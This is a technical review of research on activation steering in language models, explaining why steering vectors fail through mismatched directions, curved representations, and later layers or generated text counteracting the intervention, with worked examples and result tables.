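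Success on familiar prompts is weak evidence that a direction means the same thing everywhere, because every smooth network responds linearly to a small enough push. Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors keep their meaning when the prompt changes by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applying the vectors again. Behaviours that had been steerable mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the effects were smaller on average. The vectors transferred somewhat worse where the new instruction had moved the unsteered score further. The mismatch account gives no particular reason to expect this, whereas a control theorist would say that the gain depends on the operating point.

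### How disagreeing examples cancel

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the cause in the training examples. They used 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. They counted a question as anti-steerable if steering at α = 1 lowered its score. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, and the rate ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

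A vector with no systematic effect would also produce a rate near 50%, because it would slightly lower about half the scores and slightly raise the rest. Only the size of the changes, or separate clusters like those Tan and colleagues found, can distinguish such a vector from one that strongly helps some prompts and strongly harms others.

To predict these rates, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector v. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Datasets with higher average cosines, meaning their differences were less scattered, had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

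A made-up example shows why disagreement could matter. Suppose the texts behind an apology vector mix apologies for the model's own mistakes with condolences. In a stream with two entries, a mistake apology differs from a plain answer by (2, 1), and a condolence differs by (−2, 1). The second entry reflects a polite tone, which doesn't affect the score. For each unit of the first entry, the score rises by 1 on mistake prompts and falls by 1 on condolence prompts.

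| Training pairs | Mean vector v | Average length of a difference ÷ length of v | Gain on mistake prompts | Gain on condolence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mistakes | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 mistakes, 1 condolence | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 mistakes, 2 condolences | (0, 1) | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

With an even mix of mistakes and condolences, the components that affect the apology score cancel. The remaining vector is short and makes the text more polite without changing that score. With three mistakes to one condolence, the vector has the intended effect on mistake prompts and the opposite effect on condolence prompts. Yet each kind of apology has a vector with a gain of 2, so both are easy to steer separately.

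*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same datasets, reports the ratio in the table's third column for real behaviours. It was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied little within each dataset, so the higher ratios came from poorly matched directions. When all the differences have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by their average cosine with v, so ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and 0.25.

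For 500 unrelated differences, the ratio would be about 22, the square root of 500. Even the least steerable behaviours therefore have a clear common direction, but that direction may be the wrong one, like the polite tone in the example.

Cancellation can also be harmless. These experiments record the stream at the answer letter, so each difference includes the difference between A and B, whose sign changes from question to question. Suppose the first entry represents the behaviour, the second represents the letter, and the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0), which steers correctly on every prompt even though the ratio is 3.2. A high ratio indicates a problem only if the behaviour itself cancels.

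Braun's second predictor is how well v separates the examples with the behaviour from those without it. Each example gets a position along the line through the two class means, and the discriminability index is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. For steerable behaviours, the classes formed two distinct groups. For the others they overlapped, so the same shift could not carry every example from one class to the other. Higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

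Braun also trained two standard classifiers, which found directions that separated the classes even for the least steerable behaviours. This does not show that a better steering direction was available, because with 1,000 examples in a stream of 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The direction that best detects a behaviour may also lie at a wide angle to the one that changes it, so good separation does not guarantee control.

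### Does better agreement make steering work?

These results come from one model, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* finds the same pattern in six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 38 datasets. Its best predictor of steerability is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two classes. The correlation was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. It was still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets, so the ratio also helps identify which layers will work for a given behaviour.

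The same study tested a possible reason on artificial activations, where the concept's true direction was known. The signal-to-noise ratio rose with how well v recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91) but was almost unrelated to the maximum overlap between the artificial features. This supports the milder version of the mismatch account, in which steering works to the extent that the experimenter finds the right direction. But the artificial data contained a true direction by design, and a real behaviour may not have one.

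Overlap may matter more in real models. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examined sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many feature directions. In a model with 9 billion parameters, features whose directions were more similar to their nearest neighbour's tended to be less steerable (rank correlation −0.49). Correlations elsewhere were weaker.

Part of the link between agreement and steerability comes from how steerability is measured. Steerability is a slope per unit of α, so doubling the length of v doubles the slope at small doses without improving the direction. Differences that disagree produce a shorter v and therefore a lower slope, which an operator could offset with a larger α. But length can't explain the whole link, because Braun and colleagues found that agreement also predicts the share of anti-steerable questions, and changing the length of v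 doesn't change the sign of the gain.

An experiment with different training prompts is harder to reconcile with the idea that disagreement causes the failures. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or an answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no type of prompt was clearly better, and for every type, between 29% and 43% of test questions were anti-steerable.

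Some of these prompts almost eliminated the disagreement among the differences. Braun found that when the prompts included an instruction but no filled-in answer, vectors from as few as ten pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the vector from the full set. Steering did not improve, though it should have if the disagreement caused the unreliable steering. This is probably because every positive example contained the same instruction, so the differences had the instruction in common rather than the behaviour. Braun instead thinks that some behaviours have no good linear representation, which no choice of training text can fix. However, the test questions all used the original format, which may have favoured the vectors that came from it.

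Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about single directions. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, they argue that a useful one often exists, but that experimenters fail to find the right layer and coefficient for it. For each concept, they used an optimisation program to try 50 combinations of layer and coefficient, and a judge model scored the resulting text. The best layer varied considerably between concepts, unlike what Tan and colleagues found for two-option questions. Tests at one fixed layer may therefore overstate how many behaviours are unsteerable.

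Robertson and colleagues also used geometry to narrow the search. They ranked the layers by how well the differences agreed just before the model began its answer, and searched only the top 15. With this limit, reaching 95% of the best score found took 39.8% fewer trials on average, though that best score could still be poor.

Granularity, their measure of remaining difficulty, measures how far a concept's direction rotates from one question to the next. Its correlation with the best score was −0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between concepts. A wider search can therefore find settings that work for some concepts that had seemed impossible to steer, but concepts whose direction depends on the question tend to stay hard to steer.

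### Concepts on curved surfaces

If a concept lies on a curved surface, we would expect its direction to rotate from place to place. For example, when a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later".

Curvature can also produce one-way steering. Suppose a behaviour corresponds to the angle of a point on a circle of radius 1. Later layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so only the angle matters to them. The point starts at 60°, or (0.50, 0.87), and the steering vector is (0, 1). Adding the vector moves the point to (0.50, 1.87), which raises the angle by only 15°, to 75°. Subtracting it moves the point to (0.50, −0.13), which lowers the angle by 75°, to −15°. No positive dose can raise the angle past 90°.

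*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows such curves. It maps each activation to new coordinates where a curved path can become straight, based on second- or third-degree polynomials of the activation's entries. It then moves the activation a fixed step in the direction from one class mean to the other and maps the result back. The part of the activation that the new coordinates don't capture stays unchanged. Because the mapping is nonlinear, the same step becomes a different vector for each activation.

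Raval and colleagues compared this with ordinary straight-line steering in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four show the increase in a judge's rating of free text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour or tone | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
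|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. In free text it won three, lost four and tied one, with large losses on humour and rudeness in Llama. The straight vector barely changed corrigibility in Phi, but a different intervention at the same layer raised the matching answer by more than 90 points. At least in this case, the weak response came from the vector rather than from a limit on what the model could do.

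It is less clear that curvature explains the gains. Raval and colleagues estimated curvature by training a separate network to describe the surface the activations lie on, then dividing the distance along that surface by the straight-line distance in that network's coordinates. They interpret a ratio other than 1 as evidence that the surface isn't flat. But as they define it, the ratio would also differ from 1 for a flat surface if the network stretched or shrank its coordinates.

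On artificial spheres, the two methods performed about equally well when curvature was low, but the curved method stayed much closer to the surface when curvature was high. This shows that the method handles curvature when it is present. In a real model, curved steering might do better simply because it adapts the vector to the current activation. A method that did this without assuming a curved surface would be a useful comparison.

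### When steerability appears in training

Most studies examine finished models, where it is hard to tell whether steering fails because the model can't produce a behaviour or because the vector is poor. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the model CrystalCoder through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took saved copies from different points, briefly fine-tuned each on dialogue so that it could follow requests, and extracted directions for six emotions. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the steered replies.

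Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Even before then, the model could express anger when a prompt called for it. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end.

The internal representation of anger changed over the same period. Until about 48% of the way through training, the direction that She and colleagues extracted had little relation to the model's activations and looked like noise. After 68%, the direction and the activations were strongly aligned in the upper layers. Similarly, on question-answering tests, steering towards correct answers reduced accuracy in early copies of the model and raised it in later ones.

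This is good evidence that being able to produce a behaviour and being steerable towards it are different things. It also fits the mismatch account, since steering began to work when the concept became easier to separate from others. But training changes every layer, including those that process the vector after the operator adds it, so the gain of a perfectly matched vector might have risen too. The experiments also used a single steering coefficient for all the emotions. If the stream's length changed during training, that coefficient was larger relative to the stream at some points than at others. Judging when steerability "emerged" also depends on ChatGPT's ratings, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

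### Where the two accounts make different predictions

A control theorist can accept nearly all of this evidence. Since the gain is the dot product of v and w = Jᵀ∇y, a badly matched vector lies almost at right angles to w or points away from it. In the apology example, w is (1, 0) on mistake prompts and (−1, 0) on condolence prompts. Mismatch is then one way the gain can be low or inconsistent, and an experimenter can roughly estimate it before steering by computing the cosines and separation scores.

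The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why v and w are badly matched. Only the control-theoretic account's stronger claims, which go beyond the gain formula, lead to different predictions that experiments could test.

The most direct test is to replace the vector while keeping the layer and maximum dose the same. Every replacement should fail if the behaviour is out of reach, but if the original was badly matched, some other vector should work, as happened with corrigibility in Phi.

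Comparing w across prompts would show which version of the mismatch account is right. If w points in much the same direction on every prompt, its average is a fixed vector that should work on most prompts, and the original method failed to find it. If w varies widely, no fixed vector can work well and the operator needs feedback, so both accounts of the failures lead to the same remedy.

One-way curves are harder for the mismatch account to explain. If the score depends linearly on the stream, a badly matched vector can flatten the dose-response curve or tilt it the wrong way, but can't bend it. A bend requires something nonlinear, such as a curved surface or saturation. An experimenter could tell these two apart by pushing the stream to the flat part of the curve and computing w again there. On a curved surface, w will have turned, so a push in the new direction will still change the behaviour.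 If the response has saturated, w will have shrunk almost to zero, and no small push in any direction will have much effect.

An experimenter could test anti-steerable prompts by swapping the answer letters and leaving the question unchanged. If the vector contains too much of the letter A, the sign of the gain should flip with the letters. If the sign depends on the state of the behaviour itself, it should stay the same after the swap but change with the dose or the model's unsteered score. Poor separation is also an unlikely explanation for inverted steering vectors, since these vectors detect the behaviour well.

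## The case that the model corrects the intervention

Even a well-matched steering vector may fail, because the operator doesn't control what the model computes next. The change passes through all the remaining layers, and the model then reads its own steered text before it produces the next token. Either process could reduce or cancel the effect. This explanation rests on three findings: networks compensate for the loss of internal parts, small changes to their activations often barely affect the output, and a large model sometimes abandons a steered answer and starts again. If all this happens without any training against steering, later computation may remove an added vector as it would any other disturbance.

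### Later layers compensate for missing parts

Researchers first found compensation by removing, or ablating, components rather than by adding vectors. Ablation usually means replacing a component's output with zeros, an average, or its output on another prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

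One study compared a layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated and later layers had reacted. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large because ablation can also disrupt the later layers.

Two reactions explained the difference. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

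This effect, usually called self-repair, can occur without a backup that switches on when something breaks, though the name suggests one. Suppose one component promotes an answer and another always cancels part of its contribution. Removing the first component also removes the cancellation, so the answer loses less support than expected. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated the two possibilities by changing a component gradually. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false counterpart. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement and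 0 is halfway between. At each value, they measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict.

A backup would stay at its resting level until the core's signal became weak, and then switch on. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0 and γ is a fixed slope. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they oppose the core, and the 16 with positive slopes relays.

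A counterweight therefore offsets part of the core's effect in the intact model too. Suppose the core adds 4.0 to a score and its counterweights subtract 2.8, for a net contribution of 1.2. Ablating the core lowers the score by only 1.2. An experimenter who expected a loss of 4.0 would conclude that the model had repaired 70% of the damage, even though no component had started doing anything new.

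In steering, a counterweight subtracts from the gain. If a steering vector acts through the core in this example, its gain falls from 4.0 to 1.2, and the operator can compensate with a dose 3.3 times as large, as long as the text stays coherent. Control theory also predicts that proportional cancellation can't produce a one-way curve, because it weakens positive and negative doses equally, and that it can't reverse the effect unless the counterweights are stronger than the signal they oppose. In Chinchilla, compensation was only partial at every layer past the thirteenth.

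The straight-line result comes mainly from one task, scored at one token, and the response flattened beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may not outnumber relays elsewhere. But opposition between layers seems common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that in five of seven major open model families, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions on nearly all tokens.

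### What becomes of an added vector

Ablation shows how a network reacts to losing a component, but steering adds a vector. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at an early layer and compared the residual stream at each later layer with that of an unsteered run. The difference along the added vector's direction shrank exponentially across those layers, so they must have added something that points the other way.

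This is the most direct evidence that later layers cancel an added vector, but the vector's effect can survive in another form. Hahami and colleagues also added a vector to one sentence in a list and asked the model which sentence contained an "injected thought". With ten sentences, accuracy reached 88% for early layers, against 10% for guessing. In a five-sentence version, they applied the unembedding matrix to the stream at intermediate layers to see when the answer appeared. Accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20, while the original vector was fading.

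Later layers had evidently turned the vector into something else that still determined the answer. In the gain formula, Jv no longer pointed along v but still affected the score. To show that correction caused a steering failure, an experimenter must therefore show that the effect on the behaviour disappeared, not just that v faded.

### Plateaus and dead zones

Counterweights cancel the same share of a push whatever its size. Other experiments suggest that networks almost completely absorb small pushes but respond strongly to larger ones. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two unrelated prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final residual stream had moved.

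The final stream changed little near either prompt and sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions, and *Activation plateaus* (2025) calls them activation plateaus. Networks with random weights showed almost no plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with training, so networks learn the plateaus. The jumps also became sharper with model size, up to the largest models tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

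Control engineers call a range of inputs that produces no response a dead zone. A worn steering wheel has one, because the driver can turn it slightly before the car's wheels move. If a dead zone causes a flat dose-response curve, a larger dose should eventually work, even though the gain at α = 0 is almost zero. This prediction doesn't follow from the flat curve alone.

A dead zone could also produce one-way steering. Suppose a prompt starts near one edge of its plateau, so that the score doesn't respond to any α between −0.2 and 1.5. An experimenter who tries only −1 and +1 will find that the vector can lower the behaviour but not raise it. At α = 2, the vector should raise it too. If the response had saturated instead, increasing α to 2 would make little difference. A dead zone should also make the direction that works vary between prompts, depending on which edge is closer.

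But in typical steering curves, log-odds change roughly in proportion to α at small doses. The layer may explain the difference, because operators usually steer in the middle of the network. When Janiak and colleagues repeated their test after the seventh layer of one model, the jump was still there but smoother.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the middle layers directly. They describe activations as lying in basins, regions where later layers draw nearby points together relative to their surroundings. They propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. If so, steering can fail because the dose is too small to move the activation into the new basin, or so large that it pushes the activation past it.

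They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the dose that would place the activation at the lowest point of the next basin, and compared the results with those from the best fixed dose. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was still in a non-Chinese script, excluding ambiguous tokens such as punctuation.

| Method of choosing the dose | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
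|---|---|---|
| Best fixed dose | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Dose chosen from the basins | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best dose for each token, found by trying them | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basins therefore contain information about the right dose. But choosing the dose this way closed only about 9% of the gap between the fixed dose and the best possible one on Wikipedia, and 37% on other web text. Either most of the avoidable failures had some other cause, or the method located the basins poorly.

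### Which directions later layers resist

A plateau could help a network suppress noise. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than their streams have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each active feature then produces a weak false signal for others, and to compute with these features, the network has to suppress the false signals without suppressing the real ones. Later layers should therefore resist pushes in arbitrary directions more than pushes along features.

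Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the stream at layer 2, for the last token of a short text, towards a chosen direction without changing the stream's length. They measured how far this moved the stream at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum movements, so that both directions could reach it.

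Earlier work had already shown that some directions have larger effects than others. The new test was whether a mixture of two directions needs a larger rotation than either direction alone. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two directions at right angles, and θ the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

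If p = 2, later layers don't resist mixtures of the two directions more than the directions themselves. If p is greater than 2, they do. When both directions break the plateau at the same angle, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone, where sin θ measures the size of the push. The last column of the table gives this factor for the average exponents.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
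|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Direction optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Difference of means for random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random direction | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

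The first three types are attempts to find the model's features, and the others are controls. The difference-of-means result also held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The differences are consistent but small. If two concept directions each break the plateau at 30°, an even mixture breaks it at about 32°. The effect may be larger for the model's true features, since p was between 3 and 3.4 in a toy network whose features were known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may not be error correction. For example, activations may lie on a curved surface, with later layers returning them to it after any small departure.

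The result suggests that correction is not the main cause of steering failures. Difference-of-means vectors are among the directions that later layers seem to favour. A vector that mixes several concepts should meet slightly more resistance, which would link the correction account to the mismatch account, but a few per cent more resistance can't make a vector useless. The experiment measured how far the whole stream moved, which may be a lot even when the intended behaviour barely changes.

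### Correction in the written text

A model can also correct itself after it has begun to write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied answers in which a model goes off topic, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and starts again while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

The experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each model answered 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while the experimenters added an irrelevant sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. They adjusted the strength of each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the tested model explicitly restarted, and scored each attempt.

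Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, compared with at most 1.2% for the other models. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8%, compared with less than 1% for each of the others. In one response, a feature for body positions turned an explanation of probability into a discussion of standing and sitting. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to optics. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The other models were all smaller, but they also differed in training, and some differed in architecture, so it isn't clear why Llama 3.3 70B restarted more often.

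The model might restart because it detects the added vector in its activations, or only because it recognizes that its own text is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues used a prefilling control to separate these possibilities. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses as the start of its own answer and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. When it was steered throughout on the same source prompts, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

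The written text alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model monitoring its activations. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful, although the size of the difference in rates is uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues needed long off-topic passages for this test, so it excluded prompts on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked what keeps an answer on topic after a restart. In 447 successful restarts, the text that followed scored an average of 54.5 while steering continued. When they gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length, its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. They leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. The comparison also favours the successful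 restarts, because the experimenters selected those responses for having improved but did not select the other continuations.

Some evidence suggests that internal features matter too. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not. But the 26 features could help the model read the text or produce corrective phrases, so the result doesn't show that the model detects the steering itself.

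Explicit restarts are too rare to explain most steering failures, and they can't explain failures on two-option questions, where the experimenter reads the log-odds before the model writes anything. Even in free text, a vector for flattery may trigger fewer restarts than one for body positions, because flattering text can still answer the question. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features for a similar reason, since models have difficulty recognising their effects as abnormal. Unannounced corrections could be more common, but the judge built to find them counted many responses as recoveries that a human did not.

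In control theory, disturbance rejection means measuring a system's output and counteracting unwanted influences on it, as cruise control does when a car reaches a hill. Text generation contains a real feedback loop, since each new token becomes part of the next input. In this loop, the steering vector is the disturbance and the written text is the measurement. But applying these terms to restarts mostly just renames the finding. Nobody has identified the target that the model compares its text with, or a rule for how strongly it reacts, so the theory can't predict how often a model will restart or at what dose.

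The comparison suggests one more experiment, which is to keep the disturbance but remove the measurement, by continuing to steer while blocking the model's attention to its off-topic text. The restarts should stop if they depend on the model reading that text, and continue if they depend on it detecting the vector in its activations.

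## Are unsteerable behaviours out of reach?

A behaviour is out of reach in the control-theoretic sense only if every permitted intervention fails to produce it, so a flat dose-response curve for one vector is not enough to show this. Whether any behaviour meets this condition depends on which interventions are permitted and how hard the experimenter searches. Researchers who searched freely through prompts or vectors found that models can produce almost anything, but those who sampled ordinary instructions found large gaps in what models can produce.

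### Any output, given the right prompt

The earliest claims are about prompts. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can put a chatbot into any state by choosing what to type. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, so they restricted the question to meanings, where a meaning is a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some probability, however small, and that under stronger conditions it will almost certainly do so, given enough time and memory. Their argument is deductive, based on conditions that define a well-trained model, and they present no experiments on the controllability claim itself.

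If every meaning is reachable, reachability can't explain why some behaviours are hard to control. An explanation needs a limit on the input. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) cap the length of the prompt. For a given text, their reachable set contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset if at most a fraction ε of the target outputs lie outside these sets.

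An optimisation program tried to make a chosen token the most likely continuation of each of many Wikipedia passages by adding up to ten tokens before the passage. In models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, it succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next. With k = 10, ε is therefore at most 0.03 for these targets. The program succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens that were most likely before it added anything. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after it added four tokens or fewer.

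A very low score without intervention is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is out of reach. But the test covers only one token and assumes that the model always outputs the most likely one, whereas an apology or a flattering answer takes many tokens. The success rates are also lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on how far a short prompt can move the output of a single attention head, though not of a whole model. The limit depends on the singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector.

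### Unreachable in a sample

Sampling inputs instead of searching for them can give a negative result a statistical guarantee. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box. It draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution, runs the model, scores the outputs and divides the range of scores into N bins. A bin counts as reachable from a given starting context if a random input produces a score in that bin with probability at least p.

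The number of samples follows from a short argument. One sample misses such a bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, and to have at least one sample per bin, the experimenter needs

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

For N = 20 and δ = p = 0.05, the fraction is −5.99 / −0.0513 = 116.8, so 117 samples are enough to be 95% confident of having seen every bin that at least 5% of inputs reach. An output that occurs on 1% of inputs still has a 31% chance of never appearing in 117 samples. Lowering p to 0.001 raises the requirement to 5,989 samples.

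Cheng and colleagues count a value as controllable if it is reachable from at least 90% of starting contexts. To estimate which values qualify, they sample contexts and keep only the values that appear from every one of them. Their settings call for at least 57 contexts. Even if the estimate for each context is accurate, a value reachable from exactly 90% of contexts passes all 57 checks only about 0.25% of the time, and a value reachable from 99% passes 56% of the time. The procedure is guaranteed to keep a value only if it is reachable from every context, although Cheng and colleagues state that it leaves out no controllable value. It can therefore label a value "not controllable" even when the value meets their definition of controllable.

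In the main experiment, a simulated user asks a model for a story with a specific formality between 0 and 1, and a separate network scores the story. If the score is off, the user tells the model the score, says whether the story was too formal or too informal, and asks again, for up to five turns. When the first request came without examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters was fully controllable. When it included five example stories with their formality levels, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

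Gemma3-4B had the same weights in both conditions, so the bare request failed because of the input. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that stories exist at both ends of the formality scale, and they describe the requested values as reachable with some input. In these experiments, "unreachable" means that the sampled inputs rarely produced the requested value. They say the guarantee does not hold for a different distribution of inputs.

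A system can also cover a range without its operator being able to choose a point in it. Two image generators produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The operator of such a system can reach every value but doesn't know which input produces it.

The framework allows activation steering as an input, but the experiments vary prompts. Random sampling would be a poor way to look for steering vectors, because in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in ten billion has a cosine above 0.1 with the best steering direction. Random vectors would therefore make almost every behaviour appear unreachable at ordinary steering strengths, even behaviours that are easy to steer. Drawing random coefficients for one fixed vector would test only that vector, so evidence that no vector works has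 to come from optimising the vector.

### A vector for almost any sentence

Optimisation over vectors is older than most steering research. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 and 2022 that searched for a vector that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. The 2022 experiments used a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and 256 texts from films, books, news and Wikipedia. For each text, an optimiser adjusted a single vector until adding it made the frozen model as likely as possible to write that text. The model then generated text with the vector added, always picking the most likely token. BLEU, which measures overlap between word sequences, is 100 for a perfect match.

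| Where the vector enters | Token positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | All | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.8 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | First only | 99.3 |
| Output, just before the logits | All | 6.7 |

Steering at the output probably fails because a constant vector there shifts the logits by the same amounts at every position, so it can favour certain words but can't put them in order. A vector added at a middle layer passes through later layers, which can turn it into different words at different positions.

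For almost any sentence, some vector could make this small model produce it. So the claim that no vector works is false for this model if the operator may choose a new vector for each text. But each of these vectors reproduces only one text, and a steering vector has to work across many prompts.

An optimised vector may also store the text itself. In the 2019 experiments, which used an older kind of network, vectors recovered random strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. With a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens, a random 28-token string contains about 400 bits. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover than random strings of similar length, so recovery also relied on what the network had learned about language. Still, optimising a vector to raise an apology score might produce one that makes the model write "I'm sorry" whatever the user asks.

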